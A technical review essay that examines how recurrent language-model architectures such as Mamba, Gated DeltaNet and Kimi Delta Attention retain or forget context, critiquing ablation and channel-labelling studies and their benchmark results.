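On books of up to 60,000 tokens, the filter kept perplexity below 20 in all three models, while the original models passed 40 soon after 10,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and question-answering tasks, Zamba2's average accuracy rose from 7.0% to 31.6% at 16,000 tokens and from 2.7% to 13.8% at 32,000. On one of these tasks, finding a passkey hidden in unrelated essays, its accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose from 0% to 73%.

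Most of these large improvements are not clearly improvements in long-range memory. In Mamba-1.4B, two code-completion tasks and two few-shot tasks account for about 90% of the total gain on LongBench-E. Nearby lines may often be enough to complete code. Accuracy on passage retrieval, which requires distant text, rose from 4.59% to 4.77%. The striking passkey result comes from Zamba2, whose attention layers could be finding the passkey themselves once the recurrent layers stop interfering.

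### Whether the gains confirm the labels

Extending the memory of global channels helped, as it should if they carry a model's long-range memory and fail by forgetting too much. Inferring from the gains that the channels are labeled correctly is less secure, partly because forgetting does not explain how badly the original models fail. A model that only lost everything older than 2,000 tokens should predict the next word about as well at 32,000 tokens as at 2,000. But in *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured a perplexity of 14.8 for Mamba2-1.3B on 4,000 tokens of a book, 129 on 8,000 and 4,642 on 32,000.

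Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, offer an explanation that fits this collapse better. They found that the maximum size of the same model's state on books was 166 at 4,000 tokens and 876 at 8,000, where the perplexity starts to rise sharply. Later layers then receive values far outside their training range. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) likewise traces the failure of Mamba-2 to an inability to forget, which it attributes to oversized states. This is nearly the opposite of Ye and colleagues' diagnosis.

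The token filter would help whether the state was losing too much or filling up, because a skipped token causes no decay and adds nothing to the state. To distinguish these explanations, one could test two variants, one that skips only the decay from these tokens and one that skips only their new content.

Lu and colleagues propose scaling A, which pulls retention factors near 1 down and those near 0 up, and they report gains in settings where scaling Δ fails. Scaling A or Δ can change retention by the same amount, but scaling Δ also changes how much input the channel takes in. Their proposal would make the slowest channels forget faster, whereas Ye and colleagues make them forget more slowly. If both edits improve long-context performance, improvement after an edit is poor evidence of what the slow channels were doing.

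Ye and colleagues do not report a control that applies the filter to channels labelled local or to an equal number of channels chosen at random. The nearest comparison is with DeciMamba, an earlier method that drops tokens from all channels. With Mamba-1.4B, DeciMamba scored 13.38% on LongBench-E and the filter scored 17.33%. But DeciMamba shortens the sequence in the deeper layers, with pruning ratios set separately for each dataset and task, so the two methods differ in more than the choice of channels.

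The threshold tests provide somewhat better evidence. Lowering θ from 0.05 to 0.00001 in Mamba2-1.3B adds channels with timescales between about 175 and 670 tokens to the global group. Average accuracy fell from 17.34% to 14.87%, while repeating the calibration with ten different sets of sequences gave a standard deviation of only 0.42 points, so filtering faster channels does seem to harm this model's accuracy. Between thresholds of 0.075 and 0.0075, accuracy varied by at most 1.2 points with no steady trend, so the exact boundary between local and global matters little.

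Reducing decay also affects prediction and reasoning differently. Wang and colleagues built a test version of Mamba-2 that suppresses decay by adjusting Δ based on the model's hidden states.

| Model | Average perplexity over five input lengths | LongBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 6,606 | 7.1% |
| Mamba-2 with the token filter | 13.72 | 13.73% |
| Mamba-2 with decay suppressed | 13.00 | 9.57% |

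The version with suppressed decay predicted text slightly better than the filtered model but did much worse on the tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that a state of fixed size must eventually map different histories to nearly the same values, however slowly it decays, so their own model adds a separate memory. Given these results, low perplexity on long inputs is weak evidence that a channel labeled global stores anything useful from far back.

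### Fixing retention at 0 and 1

Building a model in which part of the state cannot decay is a more direct test of whether decay limits memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* does this after proving that a token's influence on later outputs shrinks at least exponentially with distance. The proof applies to Mamba despite its variable step sizes, but the bound's rate depends on the largest retention factor that occurs anywhere. If that factor is 0.9999, the bound takes 10,000 tokens to fall to 1/e, so it allows very long memories.

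In Mamba models of several sizes, a token's influence fell roughly exponentially with distance, both before and after training. The researchers conclude that the preference for recent tokens comes from the architecture and not only from the statistics of text. They also trained models to classify images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while adding it to the first 32 cut accuracy only to 65.8%. With noise at the end, the accuracy of H3, an older state-space model whose step size does not depend on the input, fell from 65.4% to 56.9%. Mamba's variable step size may therefore contribute to its larger drop, although the two models also differ in other ways.

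The paper recommends that each channel have both very high and very low retention factors, because high ones preserve old content and low ones keep neighbouring tokens distinct. In more than 60% of Mamba's channels, the highest and lowest factors were less than 0.5 apart. In the worked example, with Δ = 0.01, the factors range from 0.99 to 0.85.

In the key-value recall tests above, the researchers widened the range by fixing one entry's retention at 1 and another's at 0. The figures are accuracies averaged over tests with 64, 128 and 256 pairs.

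| Fixed entries | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 71.6% |
| One at 1 | 83.6% | not reported |
| One at 0 | 72.1% | 81.4% |
| One at 1 and one at 0 | 83.2% | 93.4% |

The entry fixed at 1 raised accuracy in the two-layer model by more than 11 points. One likely reason is that it removes the link between writing and erasing, so the entry can take in a new pair and keep all the earlier ones. This is causal evidence that decay limited recall in these models. However, the researchers added these entries before training, so the result does not show that slow channels in a normally trained Mamba play the same role. Testing that would require switching those channels off.

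### Geometric spacing of decay rates

Mamba's default values of A are evenly spaced, which crowds the timescales at the fast end. At Δ = 0.01, the two slowest entries have timescales of 100 and 50 tokens, and the two fastest have 6.7 and 6.25. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* measures the overlap between two entries by the cosine similarity of their decay curves. The similarity is 0.94 for the slowest pair and 0.9995 for the fastest, so the two fastest entries are almost duplicates.

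The method proposed in the paper, PoST, makes two changes. It keeps the decay rates in order throughout training and starts them with geometric spacing. It also stretches the timescales as the model reads further. In the ideal scheme, the k-th of N channels has at position t a timescale of

t^((N − k)/(N − 1))

With five channels, the timescales at token 100 are 100, 32, 10, 3.2 and 1 tokens. At token 10,000 they are 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The slowest channel always spans the whole text so far. In Mamba-2, the stretching applies only to A, so it slows the decay without reducing what the channel takes in. Even with a constant Δ, such a channel has no single timescale to read from its weights.

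Models trained on 2,048-token sequences had to find statements hidden in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Model | Standard | With PoST |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 180 million parameters | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Mamba-2, 440 million parameters | 24.4% | 28.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 180 million parameters | 28.9% | 29.8% |
| RWKV-7, 180 million parameters | 25.5% | 25.1% |

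The gain was large for the small Mamba-2 and slight or absent for the other two recurrent designs. At 440 million parameters, the gain also came mostly from texts within the training length. On the simplest version of the task at 4,096 tokens, accuracy dropped from 30.4% to 16.2%. Every comparison changes the spacing and the stretching together, so the results cannot show which one helped.

The paper attributes Mamba-2's weakness to timescales that have collapsed into a narrow, fast band, and supports this with plots of the trained values of A. But timescales depend on the product of A and Δ. With A = −1, Mamba's default spread of Δ gives initial timescales from 10 to 1,000 tokens, so a narrow range of A is compatible with a wide range of timescales. Lu and colleagues similarly plotted the retention that each A in the public Mamba2-1.3B would give at Δ = 1, and found values near 0 and near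 1 side by side throughout the layers. Establishing a collapse would require measuring the products of A and Δ on real text.

### Step sizes that follow local patterns

Measured step sizes can still be misleading if the model sets them from superficial cues. Mamba computes the step size Δ after a short convolution that combines each token with a few neighbours. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, You, Tang and colleagues (2024) suspected that this makes what the model keeps depend on local patterns instead of the content it will need later. They trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba to recall values paired with keys, then moved the pairs to other places in the text.

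| Position of the pairs in testing | Trained with pairs at the start | Trained with pairs at the end | Trained with pairs scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| End | 15.4% | 99.4% | 78.1% |
| Scattered | 22.4% | 54.1% | 81.0% |

The model trained with pairs at the start still gave most weight to the beginning of the text when the pairs were elsewhere. In another test, the same key appeared four times with different values, and the model tended to return a value from the part of the sequence where the pairs had appeared in training. Its apparent long memory came partly from retaining the beginning of the text regardless of content.

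To test the role of Δ, You and colleagues multiplied it by the output of a second convolution that covers a much longer stretch of text. In the hardest task, with four-token keys and eight-token values scattered through the text, accuracy rose from below 5% to 80.5%. Making the state two or four times larger instead left accuracy below 5%. For the model trained with pairs at the start, accuracy on pairs at the end rose from 15.4% to 42.0%. Since the new convolution acts only through Δ, the choice of step sizes was clearly a bottleneck in the hardest task. It is less clear that the short convolution causes the preference for certain positions. Its window of a few tokens does not contain enough information to distinguish the start of a text from its end, so that information would have to come from the state of earlier layers.

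This dependence on patterns matters for the labels in *LongMamba* because Ye and colleagues set their cutoffs assuming that any input of a given length has the same distribution of Δ as their calibration text. Their ten calibration sets gave similar results, but all ten came from the Pile. Recomputing the labels on source code, dialogue and lists of key-value pairs would show how many channels stay global when the text changes.

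## Switching off slow channels in Mamba

Ye and colleagues sorted Mamba channels into local and global ones and lengthened the memory of the global ones, but did not switch them off. Two other studies from 2025 chose channels by how slowly they decay and disrupted them. One did this while the model recalled names from a list, and the other while it completed factual statements.

### A U-shaped memory for lists

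In the list experiment from *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues gave Falcon Mamba 7B and a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara." Each list ended with the start of one of its statements, such as "Mike likes", and the model had to supply the missing name. Every subject, relation and object was a single token. The researchers tested each list position with 50 different lists.

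Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, with the best recall at the beginning of the list (the primacy effect) and at the end (the recency effect). Steady decay explains only recency, because older items always leave a weaker trace. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports a first-item advantage in simpler state-space models too. Airlangga and colleagues suspected that certain channels store the first items long-term.

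To find these channels, they computed a memory coefficient for each of a channel's entries:

M = f_2 · f_3 · … · f_n

Here f_t is the entry's retention factor at token t, and n is the last token of the list. A channel counts as long-term memory if M is at least 0.7 in more than 70% of its entries (at least 12 of the usual 16).

A list of eight statements has about 32 tokens, counting full stops. For a channel to count as long-term memory on that list, its twelfth-slowest entry must have a timescale of at least 87 tokens. With Mamba's default values of A, the slowest entry's timescale is twelve times longer, about 1,040 tokens, so the average Δ has to be just under 0.001, the bottom of the default starting range. For 32 statements, the twelfth-slowest entry must have a timescale of about 356 tokens, so a channel can count as long-term memory on a short list but not on a longer one.

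The retention factors come from running the model on a single list, so this is a gate-measured timescale. Success with this method supports choosing channels by their gate values on text similar to the test text, but it does not show that one could have found the same channels from the weights alone.

The coefficient may also exclude some of the channels that store the first item, because the product starts at the second token and so includes the retention factor at the first object, "Sara". A channel with A = −1 and Δ = 5 at that token would take in the name strongly and might hold it until the end of the list. But its retention factor at "Sara" is only 0.007, so M is close to zero. Unless training has moved A close to zero, the rule therefore selects channels whose Δ stays small throughout, which take in little of any token.

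In Falcon Mamba 7B, the selected channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17. Airlangga and colleagues call them a sparse subset, but most channels in the densest layer may have been selected, because the axis of their plot of channels per layer runs to 8,000 and each layer has 8,192 channels.

### Erasing the first item

Airlangga and colleagues took the three layers with the most long-term channels and set the retention factors of those channels to zero at the first statement. Recall of the first name dropped sharply, but it stayed largely intact when they made the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen channels.

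They report the accuracies only in plots, so the figures here are approximate. On lists of eight statements, first-name accuracy was around 80% without the intervention. Depending on the thresholds, it fell to as low as about 60% when they changed one layer and about 20% when they changed two or three. On lists of 16, the most damaging settings brought it close to zero. With only 50 lists per position, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, but the largest drops are much larger than that.

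The effect was weaker in Mamba 1.4B, where producing it required lowering both thresholds to 0.5 and changing three layers. When only one layer was changed, accuracy on lists of 16 statements varied only between about 46% and 48%, a difference of one list in 50. With 32 statements, the model recalled the first name only about one time in eight before the intervention, so accuracy had little room to fall.

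Setting f_t to zero erases what the channel held before token t, but the channel still takes in token t. A reset at "Sara" would erase the subject and relation but leave the object, while a reset at the full stop would erase all three. Airlangga and colleagues say only that the reset happens at the first statement, so it is unclear which part of the statement the channels were needed for.

Resetting the channels has an advantage over removing them, because they still work normally for the rest of the list. But later items have not arrived when the reset happens, so their recall should survive even if the same channels store them too. The experiment therefore can't show that the channels are reserved for early input. Moving the reset later in the list would test this. If the channels store items from the whole list, a reset after the fourth statement should harm recall of the first four names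 but not the others.

Slow channels may not be the only source of the first-item advantage. Airlangga and colleagues also started the state of layer 31 at random values between 0 and 1 instead of at zero, and recall of names in the middle of the list improved. They suggest that a zero initial state favours early items.

### Random channels as a control

If long-term channels are rare in the model, a random sample consists mostly of fast channels. A channel with a timescale of 5 tokens loses 99.6% of its content between the end of the first statement and the end of an eight-statement list. Resetting it at the first statement therefore makes almost no difference by the time the question arrives, whatever the channel normally does.

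This control shows that resetting that many channels is not harmful in itself. But the random channels were very unlikely to have retained the first name, so the lack of harm from resetting them is little evidence of why the selected ones mattered. The selected channels also came from only three layers, and Airlangga and colleagues do not specify whether the random ones came from the same layers. If nearly all channels in a layer are slow, that layer has too few fast channels for a comparison of equal size.

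Jiang and Zhang (2026) later showed how misleading a random control can be. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, they looked for units whose Δ is unusually large at the marker that begins a text. These units were channels in Mamba-1, the original version, and heads in Mamba-2, where a head is a group of channels that share one Δ. The researchers silenced these "specialists" and tested whether the model could still find a statement hidden in a longer text. For comparison, they silenced the same number of random units and, separately, other units from the same layers with the largest average input to the softplus that produces Δ. The table gives the share of 30 trials in which the model succeeded.

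| Units silenced | Mamba-1 2.8B, 1,024 tokens | Mamba-1 2.8B, 2,048 tokens | Mamba-2 2.7B, 1,024 tokens | Mamba-2 2.7B, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Specialists | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random units | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Units matched by size of Δ signal | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

In Mamba-1, specialists made up about 29% of all channels. The model still worked after losing that many random channels, but removing a matched set of other channels did as much damage as removing the specialists. The random control alone would have made the specialists seem uniquely important. In Mamba-2, removing the specialists did more damage than removing either the random or the matched channels.

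The Mamba-1 result is more relevant because Falcon Mamba also uses that design. However, Jiang and Zhang selected channels for a large Δ at one marker rather than for slow decay, so it is unclear whether Airlangga and colleagues' channels would fail a matched comparison.

### Distractors and repeated relations

Airlangga and colleagues also inserted 192 or 384 random tokens between the list and the question. Accuracy fell at every position, especially for the most recent names. We would expect this if recent names are mostly in fast channels and the earliest names in slow ones. Over 192 tokens, a channel with a timescale of 50 keeps about 2% of its content, and one with a timescale of 1,000 keeps 83%. But the random tokens also write to the state, so interference could produce a similar pattern. Combining the random tokens with the reset would show whether recall of the first name in the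 list depends more on slow channels as the distance grows.

Lists that repeated one relation ("likes" in every statement) produced a deeper dip in the middle than lists with varied relations. To explain this, the researchers measured Δ on artificial sequences in which a token recurred at fixed intervals. Averaged over all layers, Δ was larger when the intervals were longer. They describe the opposite trend for early layers.

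They first attribute the deeper dip to faster forgetting, but frequent repetition went with a small Δ, so names in the middle may have entered the state weakly rather than faded faster. Another explanation does not involve Δ. When relations vary, the question "Mike loves" matches the right statement on two words, whereas with a repeated relation only "Mike" distinguishes that statement from the others.

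### Removing the slowest third of features

In the second study, *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) chose channels, which they call features, from the weights alone. For each feature, they summed e^A over its entries, which gives what the total retention would be at Δ = 1. They called the top third of features by this total "context-dependent" and the bottom third "context-independent".

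This ranking leaves out Δ, so it does not even give a parameter-implied timescale. A single-entry channel with A = −0.5 and a typical Δ of 0.1 has a timescale of 20 tokens. One with A = −2 and a typical Δ of 0.001 has a timescale of 500 tokens. The ranking puts the first channel higher because, at Δ = 1, it would keep 61% of its content per token and the second only 14%. In Mamba-1, all features start with the same values of A by default, so the ranking reflects only how training changed those values.

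The test used 672 short factual prompts that all the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Endy and colleagues cut the connection through which the subject's tokens influence the last token, in windows of nine consecutive layers. They cut it for all features, for the slow third or for the fast third, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Nine layers are 14% of the network in Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B, and 37.5% in the smallest models. If the thirds apply within each layer, each third contains about 1,700 of 5,120 features in Mamba-1 2.8B and about 27 of 80 heads in Mamba-2 2.7B.

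In both models and in Falcon Mamba, cutting the connection through the slow third of features had much the same effect as cutting it through all features. Cutting it through the fast third made little or no difference. Smaller versions of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 showed the same pattern. Endy and colleagues plot the effects by layer without numerical values, which makes their sizes hard to compare between the two architectures.

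The prompts are too short to test long-term memory. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject ends three tokens before the end of the prompt, and even a channel with a timescale of 5 tokens keeps 55% of its content over that distance. The short distance also makes the fast third a better control than the random channels in the list experiment, because many of its features could have carried the subject. Measuring their actual retention factors on these prompts would confirm that they could.

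Slowly decaying features also tend to have larger states. When the input is steady, an entry settles at a level proportional to 1/|A|, so it is four times as large with A = −0.5 as with A = −2. Removing the slow third may therefore do more harm simply because it removes more of the layer's output. But when Endy and colleagues cut the connections from the relation's tokens, from the first token, or from the last token to itself, the slow and fast thirds had similar effects. If only size mattered, we would expect the slow third to matter more for those tokens too.

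Cutting a connection is an intervention, so the experiment provides causal evidence that the slow third carries information about the subject, although the paper describes the analysis as "correlational". The link between that role and slow decay is still correlational, because the experiment did not change the decay.

Deletion can also have effects that are hard to interpret. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in the final layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. The connection seems unlikely to suppress right answers in normal use. Setting it to zero may instead put the later computation in a state that never normally occurs.

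Replacing a state with one from another prompt is less disruptive. In one example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) copied internal states from a prompt about Michael Jordan into the same prompt about Pelé and measured how far the answer moved from soccer to basketball. Across 400 facts, the recurrent part's output mattered mostly at the last token, which fits the idea that it brings information about the subject there. They did not separate slow channels from fast ones, but the same swap would work for selected channels.

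### Designing a stronger test

A better experiment would compare each slow channel with a faster one from the same layer that contributes equally to the output. Work on shrinking Mamba-2 models offers two measures of contribution. *GHOST* (2026) multiplies the square of a state entry by the square of its readout weight. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) averages the absolute contribution to the layer's output over 67 million tokens. Matching channels on either measure would show whether slow channels matter only because their contributions are large.

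Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removes attention heads from GPT-2 and uses statistical methods that a test of slow channels could follow. Huang chose five heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half, against 1,000 random sets of heads from the same layers. Removing the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for the random sets. Log-probability is a better measure than accuracy here because it still changes when a model almost always succeeds or fails, as Mamba 1.4B does on long lists. Although the five heads passed these controls, they did not clearly matter more for the intended task than for an unrelated one, so a test of slow channels also needs to compare the effects on intended and unrelated tasks.

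Matching fast channels for size is not enough, because they still can't hold the first item for long. The experiment also needs slow channels that the task should not depend on. To find them, an experimenter could change only the first name in a set of practice lists and measure how much each slow channel differs at the end. Channels that hardly differ are slow but do not store the name. If resetting them on new lists does just as much harm, the harm does not come from losing the name.

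The distance should vary too. The table shows how much content channels with different timescales keep if their retention stays constant.

| Timescale (tokens) | Left after 30 tokens | After 100 | After 300 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37% | 4% | under 0.01% | practically nothing |
| 100 | 74% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 300 | 90% | 72% | 37% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

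If the timescales are right, disrupting the 30-token group should harm recall at 30 tokens and barely affect it at 300. Disrupting the 300-token group should still harm recall at 300 tokens, but much less at 1,000. Detecting this pattern requires more than one list length and more than two groups of channels. Mahto and colleagues' ablation of LSTM units used many groups but did not vary the distance.

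The most direct test is to change the decay and leave the channel in place. Multiplying A by 10 shortens a timescale of 1,000 tokens to 100 without altering how strongly a new token enters the state. After 30 tokens the channel would still keep 74% of its content, but after 300 it would keep 5% instead of 74%, so recall should suffer mainly at long distances. Dividing A instead would slow the chosen channels. Lindqvist and Orvieto disabled decay altogether while their linear-attention models reproduced text in a copying task, but they also disabled erasure and new writes. After speeding up or slowing the decay, the experimenter has to check whether the state has become much smaller or larger, because that alone could affect later layers.

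### Published tests that come close

No published study appears to meet all of these conditions. Airlangga and colleagues acted on the recurrence itself and tried three list lengths, but they compared the slow channels only with random ones. Endy and colleagues compared slow with fast features but did not match them for size or vary the distance.

Jiang and Zhang come closest to a controlled test, and they also changed Δ directly. In Mamba-2, they replaced the specialist heads' input-dependent step sizes with the value given by the bias alone, the same substitution used to calculate a parameter-implied timescale. This raised the prediction loss by at most 0.16 nats (units of log-probability), while silencing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads' contribution therefore barely depended on how Δ responded to the input. But these losses cover only the first eight tokens of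 a text and the prediction of line breaks, so they don't measure the substitution's effect on long-distance retrieval.

In *SpectralShift*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the decay of Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design, by rescaling the weights that compute its retention factors. In texts of about 8,000 tokens, the average score for finding hidden statements rose from 8.6 to 32.9, and at about 32,000 tokens it rose from 10.1 to 30.5. At the longest distance tested in the shorter texts, the number of directions in the state that kept at least 1/e of their content grew from 1,036 to 1,308. The share of the hidden statement that the model wrote into such directions also grew, from 10% to 15%, so the edit did more than slow the decay. Because the edit applied to the whole network and had no matched control, it does not show what any particular slow channel does.

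In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026), 15 memory heads fall into a fast group, with timescales of 1 to 3 tokens, and a slow group, with timescales of up to 322 tokens. The researchers say they have not run the ablation needed to show that the model uses the slow group for long-range prediction.

A different approach is to find the important channels first and then measure their decay. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) used gradients to rank channels by their influence on the probability of the right token in a recall task. In Mamba, Falcon Mamba and a related recurrent model, removing the top 5% or 10% harmed recall more than removing random channels. They did not report how slowly these channels decay. If the share of slow channels among the important ones grew with the distance to the item being recalled, that would link decay to long-range recall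 without relying on a threshold.

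## Per-channel decay in gated linear attention

Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the decay of trained linear-attention channels without removing them. Some linear-attention layers lose old content both through decay and by overwriting it with new content. The decay rate does not reflect the overwriting.

### A matrix as memory

A linear-attention layer turns each token into a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t, each a list of numbers. Its state is a matrix S, which it updates and reads as follows:

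S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ, o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The matrix S has one row for each entry of the key. Writing adds the value to every row, scaled by that row's entry of the key. Reading returns a weighted sum of all stored values, with more weight on values whose keys better match the query. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own matrix, often 128 by 128.

This basic version has no decay. Mamba-2 multiplies the whole matrix by one retention factor α_t per head before each write. Gated Linear Attention (GLA) gives each row its own factor, so a head can have 128 different timescales. Here, "channel" means one of these rows, also called a key channel.

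DeltaNet forgets differently, using the delta rule:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Before writing, the layer retrieves the value for the current key and subtracts a fraction β_t of it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) explains that β_t = 1 replaces the value stored under a key of length 1, and β_t = 0 leaves it unchanged.

| Model | Decay | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
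| Plain linear attention | none | no |
| Mamba-2 | per head | no |
| GLA | per channel | no |
| DeltaNet | none | yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | per head | yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | per channel | yes |

Kimi K3, a current large model, uses per-channel decay. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers are KDA layers and the other 24 use ordinary attention.

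### Forgetting by overwriting

Under the delta rule, a write also removes part of what the layer stored under similar keys. If the old and new keys have cosine similarity c, the write multiplies the amount of the old value that the old key retrieves by 1 − βc². For random keys with 128 entries, c² averages 1/128. With β = 1, the expected fraction left after n writes is therefore (1 − 1/128)^n, a timescale of 127.5 writes. DeltaNet has no decay, so a timescale calculated from decay alone would be infinite.

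Trained models don't write random keys at full strength, so their real timescales can be much longer than such writes would give. These timescales depend on which keys arrive later, so the retention factors alone don't determine them.

The delta rule also links channels that would otherwise evolve independently. Consider a head with two key channels, a slow one with retention 1 and a fast one with retention 0. The layer stores a value v₁ under the key (0.8, 0.6) and then v₂ under the key (0.8, −0.6). In GLA, the slow channel's row of the state ends up holding 0.8v₁ + 0.8v₂, regardless of the fast channel's retention. In KDA with β = 1, it holds 0.288v₁ + 0.8v₂, so the slow channel has lost 64% of v₁ in one step even though its retention is 1. If we raise the fast channel's retention to 1 as well, the slow row holds 0.576v₁ + 0.8v₂, and the slow channel loses only 28% of v₁ with its own retention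 unchanged.

### Fast and slow channels in a copying task

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single-layer models to read 4,096 random tokens and then reproduce them. Each model had eight heads, each with a 128 by 128 state matrix. During reproduction, the model received the correct preceding tokens and its state was frozen, so the state decayed only while the model read the source.

For each channel, they averaged the logarithm of the retention factor over the source and converted the average to a half-life. This half-life measures decay from the gate and leaves out the delta rule. Then, without retraining the model, they set every retention factor to 1 while it read the source, and measured how accurately it copied.

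| Model | Channels with a half-life under one token | Accuracy, learned decay | Accuracy, retention fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA with per-head decay | 0% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GLA | 30.7% | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| KDA | 43.7% | 48.5% | 0.4% |

The models with per-head decay learned almost no decay. Half-lives exceeded a billion tokens in Gated DeltaNet and were around 200,000 tokens in the per-head version of GLA, apart from one head near 10,000. Heads with a 200,000-token half-life keep 98.6% of their content over the source, so fixing retention at 1 changed almost nothing in these models, and accuracy stayed the same to three decimal places.

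The channels of the other two models, GLA and KDA, fell into two groups. In the fast group, the median retention per token was about 7 × 10^−6 in GLA and 10^−8 in KDA, so these channels lost nearly all their content at each step. Almost all the others kept at least 95.8% of their content over 4,096 updates, a timescale of 95,000 tokens or more. Fewer than 0.4% of channels lay in between. Every head had some fast channels, leaving about 89 slow channels out of 128 in GLA and 72 in KDA.

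### What the fast channels do

The fast channels in GLA probably did not serve as a short-term memory, even though removing the fast decay harmed both models. By the time copying starts, a fast channel contains little beyond the last token the model read, and because the state is then frozen, that content stays the same at every copied position. The channel's earlier contents could not have helped either, because there is no second layer to use them and training scored only the copied tokens.

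Fixing retention at 1 fills these channels with the sum of thousands of values. Training never required keys and queries that keep those values apart, so they probably act mostly as noise when the model reads the state. If so, the drop of 8.4 points shows that the rest of the network had adapted to nearly empty channels, not that the channels had stored anything useful.

In KDA the delta rule can make this worse. Each correction depends on everything the current key returns, so unexpected content in the fast channels changes what the layer erases from the slow ones, as in the two-channel example. These errors can build up over 4,096 writes, which may explain why accuracy fell almost to zero. Fixing retention in KDA while keeping the corrections from the original run would test this explanation.

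Lindqvist and Orvieto interpret the fast channels as a failure to learn long retention, which wastes storage. Token recovery supports this. GLA recovered 2,738 tokens, or 73% of what plain linear attention recovered, and 69% of its channels were slow. KDA recovered 1,988, or 54% of DeltaNet's total, and 56% of its channels were slow. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but in both, the percentage of tokens recovered is close to the percentage of slow channels, as we would expect if the fast channels stored nothing.

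The fast channels may still have had an indirect function. The models scale every key to a fixed length, so a model could write some tokens more weakly to the slow channels by putting more of their keys into the fast ones. An experimenter could test this by ignoring the fast channels when reading the state but leaving the keys unchanged and, in a separate test, rescaling the slow part of each key to full length.

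All these figures come from one training run per model, and the models had a single layer and were trained only to copy. Language models may have a different proportion of fast channels. The paper's language models, which had about 340 million parameters, ranked differently, and KDA did best overall among the four linear-attention designs on recall benchmarks. For example, KDA scored 29.4% on extracting facts from web pages, while the other three scored 20.0% to 21.9%. Lindqvist and Orvieto did not report half-lives for these models.

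The gate in Kimi K3 also differs in that, according to Rizwan and colleagues, it has a lower limit on retention to keep the computation stable. The copying model's median retention of 10^−8 suggests that it had no such limit, or a much lower one than is usual. A limit of this kind would still allow fast channels, since a channel with a minimum retention of e^−5, or 0.7% per token, could have a half-life of only 0.14 tokens.

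### Recency without decay

Gated DeltaNet copied the beginning of a 4,096-token source less well than the end, even though it had half-lives above a billion tokens, so decay was not its only form of forgetting.

| Model | Accuracy, first eighth of the source | Accuracy, last eighth |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 87.6% | 92.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 85.3% | 90.6% |
| KDA | 44.9% | 52.3% |
| GLA | 65.9% | 67.7% |

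DeltaNet, which has no decay, and Gated DeltaNet, which has almost none, both favoured recent tokens by 5.3 points. GLA, which has no delta rule, showed almost no preference for any part of the source. In smaller copying models, the three designs with a delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention and GLA did slightly better on the first 16. The simplest explanation is that later writes overwrite part of the earlier content. Gated DeltaNet's preference for recent tokens should therefore not be attributed to decay.

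A model without decay can also fail to use distant content. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a DeltaNet language model, which has no decay, the same passage of ordinary text twice in a row. When the passage was 4,096 tokens long, the model predicted the tokens of the second copy with close to 50% accuracy, about the same as when it had not seen the first copy. After fine-tuning on copying, it reached 99.8% with a state of the same size. The original model had learned either to overwrite too much or not to look for the earlier passage, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

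### Decay in models trained on ordinary text

Some forgetting helps a model predict ordinary text, although it hurts when the task is to copy random tokens. *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (Qin, Shen and Zhong, 2025) compared ways of computing the decay in otherwise identical language models of up to about 1.45 billion parameters. At that size, per-channel decay gave a lower loss than per-head decay with all four formulas tested, by 0.013 to 0.020 nats. In delta-rule models, the loss was 2.591 without decay, 2.507 with the best per-head decay and 2.498 with the best per-channel decay, so adding decay helped far more than splitting it by channel. The per-channel version also had slightly more parameters.

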